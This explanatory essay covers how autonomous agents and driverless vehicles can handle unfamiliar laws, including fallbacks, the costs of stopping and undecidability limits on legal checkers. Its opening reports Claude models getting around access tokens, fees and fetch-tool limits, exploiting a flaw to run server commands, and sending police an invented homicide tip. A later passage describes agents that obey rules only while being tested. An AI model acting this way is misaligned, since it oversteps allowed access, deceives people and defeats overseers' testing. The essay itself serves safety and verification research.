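Agents built on language models stop less dependably than Cruise's and Waymo's cars, which stopped when they were programmed to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models mostly worked around obstacles instead of stopping. In some cases, Claude reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

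In another case, reported in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a real website to send a local police department an invented tip about a homicide. It said that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Nothing technical prevented the model from sending the tip, so it would have had to recognise for itself that it should stop.

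Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company responded by cutting off live web access in all its internal tests. Cutting off access is also a way to stop an agent, but the company did it from outside and for every test at once.

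Incident reports can't show how often models stop by themselves, because a model that stops in time rarely causes an incident. None of Anthropic's cases involved an unfamiliar law, but they bear on the advice to stop. Developers can prove that an agent with fixed plans, like the Executive, always switches to its fallback when a certain belief is present. They can instruct a language model to "stop if you are unsure of the rules", but they have no comparable proof that it will obey. The stop has to come from software that controls the agent's tools, and that software must also cover indirect routes. For example, a filter that compares web addresses with a list of forbidden sites might check only the address of the link-shortening service.

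### Four fallbacks compared

Instead of stopping, an agent with no verified behaviour can turn back before the new rules apply, ask a person, or continue under the old rules. Each alternative depends on something that may be missing when the agent needs it.

| Fallback | What it depends on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe and lawful place or state to wait in | The agent is in flight, in a traffic lane or halfway through a task |
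| Turn back | Enough warning, room and fuel | The new rule takes effect where the agent already is |
| Ask a person | A working connection and someone free who knows the new rule | Networks fail, or many agents ask at once |
| Continue under the old rules | Old and new rules that agree on the agent's next actions | The rules differ and the agent cannot tell |

Turning back before entering a new jurisdiction has a legal advantage, because the agent stays where its existing proofs still apply. A software assistant can do the equivalent by declining a foreign customer before accepting any of the customer's data. An agent cannot avoid a new rule this way if the rule takes effect in the country where it already works.

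Asking a person is the most flexible choice, since a person can read ordinary legal prose and weigh one rule against another. But the person who answers may be an expert on traffic but not on foreign traffic law. The agent also needs something to do while it waits, so asking always requires a second fallback.

Continuing under the old rules is sometimes the best option, even though it looks reckless. An aircraft about to touch down when a new rule arrives should probably land. Most countries' rules overlap a great deal. An agent can also improve its chances of complying by slowing down and keeping a larger distance from others, which will satisfy many stricter limits even if it does not know them. Caution does not help with a rule such as which side to pass on, where neither choice is safer. The monitor that Ferrando and colleagues built would not give any warning either, because it detects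 broken assumptions about the surroundings, not broken laws.

### A fallback can be illegal too

An agent that stops because it has not checked the local rules does not yet know whether they allow it to stop. German law, for example, forbids stopping on a motorway, including on the hard shoulder. A car that entered Germany by motorway and pulled over to check its plans against German law might break that law by stopping.

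The draft UN guidance has the same problem. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a car which has left its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location while complying with traffic rules. That is reasonable if the car left because of heavy snow, but if it left by crossing a border, it doesn't know the traffic rules it must comply with.

When the rules change, developers need to prove again that a fallback is lawful, as they do for any other plan. A driverless car's stored fail-safe manoeuvres do not remove this need, because their proofs cover only collisions.

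The simplest solution is to choose the fallback before the agent enters a new jurisdiction. While it is still in familiar territory, it can stop or turn back under rules it has already been verified against. It should enter only if it has a verified plan, or at least a verified fallback, for driving there. To prepare the fallback, developers need to formalise only the rules on stopping, parking and obstruction, and any that apply on the way to a stopping place. These are far fewer than the rules in the whole foreign traffic code.

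Developers can also test the fallback in advance against many kinds of failure. Fisher and colleagues suggest modelling the system so that any part may fail at any time. A model checker can then examine every resulting state and confirm that the system stays safe. Developers could include unknown rules among the failures, but the checker could not determine whether a country they had never considered permits the fallback.

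When a rule changes while an agent is working, the agent should check its fallback first. A fallback is usually much shorter than a full plan, so this check should finish sooner. If the fallback passes, the agent can wait lawfully while it checks the rest. Authorities could make this first check unnecessary by publishing, with each new rule, something every agent may lawfully do until it finishes checking. For drones this might be landing at one of a set of listed sites, and for cars it might be following the old rule for a set period.

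### The cost of needless stops

Most new rules will not affect what a given agent is about to do. A car that stopped for every amendment to a traffic code would spend much of its time waiting to learn that nothing relevant had changed. Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that continuing would break a new rule, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of stopping, including any danger the stop creates. If stopping would prevent the harm, it is the better choice when:

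p × H > C

If one new rule in 100 conflicts with the agent's plan, p is 0.01 and 99 stops in 100 are needless. Stopping is still right if breaking the rule would do more than 100 times as much harm as the stop. This is easily true when the breach could cause a mid-air collision and stopping only delays the aircraft on the ground by ten minutes, but probably not when the breach is a small parking offence and the stop blocks a lane.

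C also grows faster than the number of agents. One stationary taxi delays its passenger and a few drivers behind it, but hundreds can block one another and the tow trucks sent to fetch them. Axios notes that in an earthquake or a fire, they could also keep emergency services from reaching people. A policy that is sensible for a single car can be dangerous for a fleet. An operator could limit the damage by letting cars finish their current trips where the risk is low and holding back cars that haven't started one.

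An agent can also suspend only the tasks that a new rule affects. If the rule concerns passport data, the travel assistant can suspend bookings that need a passport and continue with the rest. This requires a quick way to identify the affected tasks, such as comparing the terms in the rule with the facts each plan uses. A mistake in that comparison could let an unlawful task continue, so the agent should suspend any task that it cannot clearly rule out.

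Faster verification would make each stop less disruptive, because the agent only has to wait until the check is finished. A car could complete a check of a few seconds while waiting at a red light, but it would need somewhere to park during a check that took hours.

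## A proof that no checker can judge every robot

Faster computers would shorten many checks, but some questions about programs can't be solved by any general method, however fast the computer. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) used this fact to argue that nobody can build a checker that correctly judges, for every robot, whether it will always obey the law. If it were also impossible to build such a checker for any individual agent, Dennis and Fisher's proposal could never work.

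### The observer and the robots

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann imagine an observer who can read a robot's program and watch what the robot does. The robots repeat a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and each cycle ends in finite time. They can also send one another instructions, such as "turn left".

The results cover only "non-trivial" properties. A property of a robot's behaviour is non-trivial if some program always satisfies it but would sometimes break it if a programmer replaced only the program's actions. A property of dealings between robots is non-trivial if there is a situation in which one possible instruction satisfies it and another breaks it. Obeying the law meets both conditions. For example, a robot can either encourage another robot to do something illegal, which is usually itself illegal, or refrain.

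The paper suggests that laws could avoid the problem by leaving no room for differing opinions, for instance by always putting a vehicle's passengers first. This seems mistaken, because a robot can break even a perfectly clear rule, so the rule is still non-trivial by the paper's own definition.

### Robots with unlimited memory

The first theorem relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for all programs. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

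Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann describe a robot that acts lawfully while it runs another program in the background, 100 steps per cycle. If the background program ever stops, the robot starts breaking the law. Judging whether the robot will always obey the law therefore means deciding whether the background program ever stops. A checker that could do this for every such robot would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

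*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and breaks a rule if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and it was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026. A proof that this program is safe would also prove the conjecture.

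### Robots with limited memory

A background program may need more and more memory, which no real robot has. The second theorem therefore covers robots with limited memory. It assumes a checker that is small and fast enough for a robot to use, and the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a checker can always correctly answer whether the instruction one robot is about to send another is lawful.
2. Take a situation in which one possible instruction is lawful and another is unlawful.
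3. Build a robot that asks the checker, before it sends anything, what a robot with its own program would do in this situation.
4. If the answer is "lawful", the robot sends the unlawful instruction. If the answer is "unlawful", it sends the lawful one.
5. Let one copy of this robot meet another in that situation, and ask the checker about them. Whichever answer it gives is wrong, so the checker in step 1 cannot exist.

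The proof applies to any checker that gives a definite answer in time for the robot to use it, however the checker works. It doesn't apply to a checker too large for any robot to carry or consult. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with a certain amount of memory needs at least roughly that much memory itself. A large computer on the ground might therefore judge robots that no onboard checker could, as long as the robots couldn't get its verdict before acting.

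### Rice's theorem

Both results resemble a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given semantic property, unless all of them have it or none do. *Intent-Driven Computing*, a 2026 paper on governing AI agents, gives ["This agent stays within its refund limit"] as an example of such a property.

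According to *Intent-Driven Computing*, no method can always correctly determine whether a given program has such a property.

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input and compute a result, but robots keep interacting and may never finish. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a closer equivalent for robots in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. They also consider a verifier that tests a robot before giving its verdict. A robot can defeat this verifier by obeying the law during the test, then breaking it if it passes and continuing to obey it if it fails. Hernandez Delgado has a similar worry about AI models that comply during testing.

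Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) replies to a related 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which argued that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary program would harm people. Fox points out that Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on how, or how fast, a program works. For example, a driverless bus can compute the right manoeuvre and still fail because it did so too late. Many legal duties, like California's two-minute rule, have deadlines, so Rice's theorem alone does not settle whether a program can check them. But the argument about the robot that defies its checker doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, so Fox's objection does not make a perfect checker possible.

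### One agent instead of every robot

An agent that verifies its own plans needs a checker that works for one agent, not for every possible robot. The theorems show that every checker misjudges some robot, but it can be a different robot for each checker, so they don't show that any particular robot is impossible to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more general point that worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

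If an agent's decision-making has a finite number of states, a program can search them all. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen accept that the question is decidable when finite automata, like the ones Gordon used, can represent both the robot's behaviour and the rule. The search may still take too long. A program with just 64 bits of memory can be in about 18 billion billion states, and a checker that examined a billion per second would need almost 600 years. The part of the agent that makes legal decisions therefore has to be much simpler than the computer it runs on.

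Developers can also build agents from parts that they have already proved correct. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain that combining such parts in ways that preserve the proven property gives an unlimited number of systems that also have it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a proof about one fixed system does not cover what it becomes after rewriting itself, and that no algorithm can predict this for every system. This is a serious problem for an agent that may rewrite itself without restriction, but an agent like Gordon's avoids it by making only changes that pass a new check.

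Programs that defeat a checker also seem unlikely to arise by accident. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million short, randomly generated programs against a rule forbidding one operation. About 1.6% broke the rule. Among the programs whose behaviour the study could determine, running each for 128 steps caught every violation. In another test, each of eight checkers judged programs written to defeat it. Seven were wrong every time, and the eighth was right only because it ran each program for the full time allowed. Random programs are not much like real software, but the contrast suggests that the theorems matter most when someone is trying to defeat the checker, or when an agent can write and run any code it likes.

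### A checker that may answer "unknown"

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann require the checker to answer yes or no. Without this requirement, the contradiction disappears:

| Checker's answer | What the defiant robot does | Is the answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "Lawful" | Sends the unlawful instruction | Yes |
| "Unlawful" | Sends the lawful instruction | Yes |
| "Unknown" | Sends either one | No |

Above all, an agent facing new rules needs a checker that never approves an unlawful plan. The agent can treat "unknown" like a rejection and try another plan or use its fallback. Some operating systems already use such a checker, the eBPF verifier, which admits small programs into the system's core only if it can prove them safe.

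The disadvantage is that the checker will reject some lawful plans. Given any checker that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that the checker cannot approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and breaks the rule if it finds any. The checker can therefore never approve it, so the search never succeeds and the program never breaks the rule. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly finds that no fixed verifier can certify every lawful case above a given level of complexity.

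If an aircraft has three plans, its checker only has to handle those three. Before deployment, developers can test the checker on the laws of several countries to find out whether it usually can.

Authorities can help by choosing rules for which compliance is easier to prove. Watching a program, as in runtime monitoring, can never confirm that it will always obey a prohibition. It may not even reveal a breach of a duty to answer every request eventually. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends requirements that a visible act can satisfy once and for all, such as publishing a signed statement before acting.

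### When the agent carries its own checker

The robot in the second proof carries a checker, just as a self-verifying agent would. What makes it impossible to judge is that it can read the verdict and then do something else. Developers can prevent this by placing the checker between the agent's plans and its controls, so that plans cannot consult the checker and only approved plans run. They can prove this before deployment, whatever rules come later:

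□(A carry_out_plan ⇒ B plan_approved)

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen go too far in concluding that their results rule out "ethical governors", programs that stop a robot from acting unethically while it operates. Such a governor only has to decide whether to allow the next action, not predict everything the robot will ever do. Melo and colleagues describe a design that judges each of a program's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a default known to be acceptable. This works if the program always produces an output and an acceptable default always exists. An agent in an unfamiliar country would therefore always need a fallback that is lawful there.

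However, blocking actions cannot enforce every rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a program that can only allow or block irreversible actions can enforce a daily limit on payments, but not a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The program cannot undo a payment once it has gone through, and if it blocked the payment to be safe, it would also stop agents that were going to send the confirmation. Checking the whole plan beforehand, as SOTERIA does, can deal with such rules.

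### Who checks the checker

Model checkers are large programs and may contain errors. An agent doesn't have to trust a checker that supplies evidence a much smaller program can test. Counterexamples are easy to test because the small program only has to replay the events and check whether the plan breaks the rule.

Evidence that a plan is lawful can also be simple. In the corrected version of the invented Request plan, an aircraft asks for permission to cross a zone and flies around it if it gets none. A large checker could supply this table, with a number for each state:

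| State | Number | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 3 | Waiting, Detouring |
| Waiting | 2 | Crossing (with permission), Detouring |
| Crossing | 1 | Landed |
| Detouring | 1 | Landed |
| Landed | 0 | Landed |

The small program compares the table with the plan. It confirms that the table includes the starting state and every state that can follow, and that no step enters the zone without permission. These two checks prove that the aircraft never enters unlawfully. The program also confirms that the number falls with every step until the aircraft lands, which proves that the aircraft lands within three steps. If the plan let the aircraft circle in Waiting, the number would not fall on that step, and the program would reject the evidence.

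The numbers can come from any source, even a language model, because the small program would reject wrong ones. "Proof-carrying code" applies the same idea to programs, each of which comes with a proof that the recipient can check. A manufacturer could do the long search on the ground and send the aircraft a plan with its proof, so only the quick test has to run on board.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI system supervise another leads to an endless chain of supervisors, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must be just as general and so needs a supervisor too. A program that only tests finished proofs doesn't have this problem. It can be short enough for people to verify thoroughly before deployment, and it doesn't have to change when the law does.

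A checker can only test the plan and the formula it receives. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, notes that people usually translate an agent into a model checker's language at least partly by hand, with no guarantee that the result matches the agent. A correct proof about a wrong model or a badly translated law would pass the test.

### Sensors and surroundings

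A proof about a program also cannot show that a camera has recognised every road sign or that other drivers will behave as expected. Developers can at least account for known error rates. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent breaks a rule when the detectors it relies on sometimes fail.

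Suppose a software assistant uses two programs to spot personal data. Each misses 1% of the files that contain any, and a file leaks only if both miss it. One in 10,000 of these files leaks if the programs' errors are unrelated, but one in 100 leaks if they always miss the same files. The method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues gives an upper limit on the leak rate that holds however the errors are related, which here would be one in 100. That limit depends on the 1% figure being right, and a program tested on documents from one country may miss far more in another, where names, addresses and identity numbers look different.
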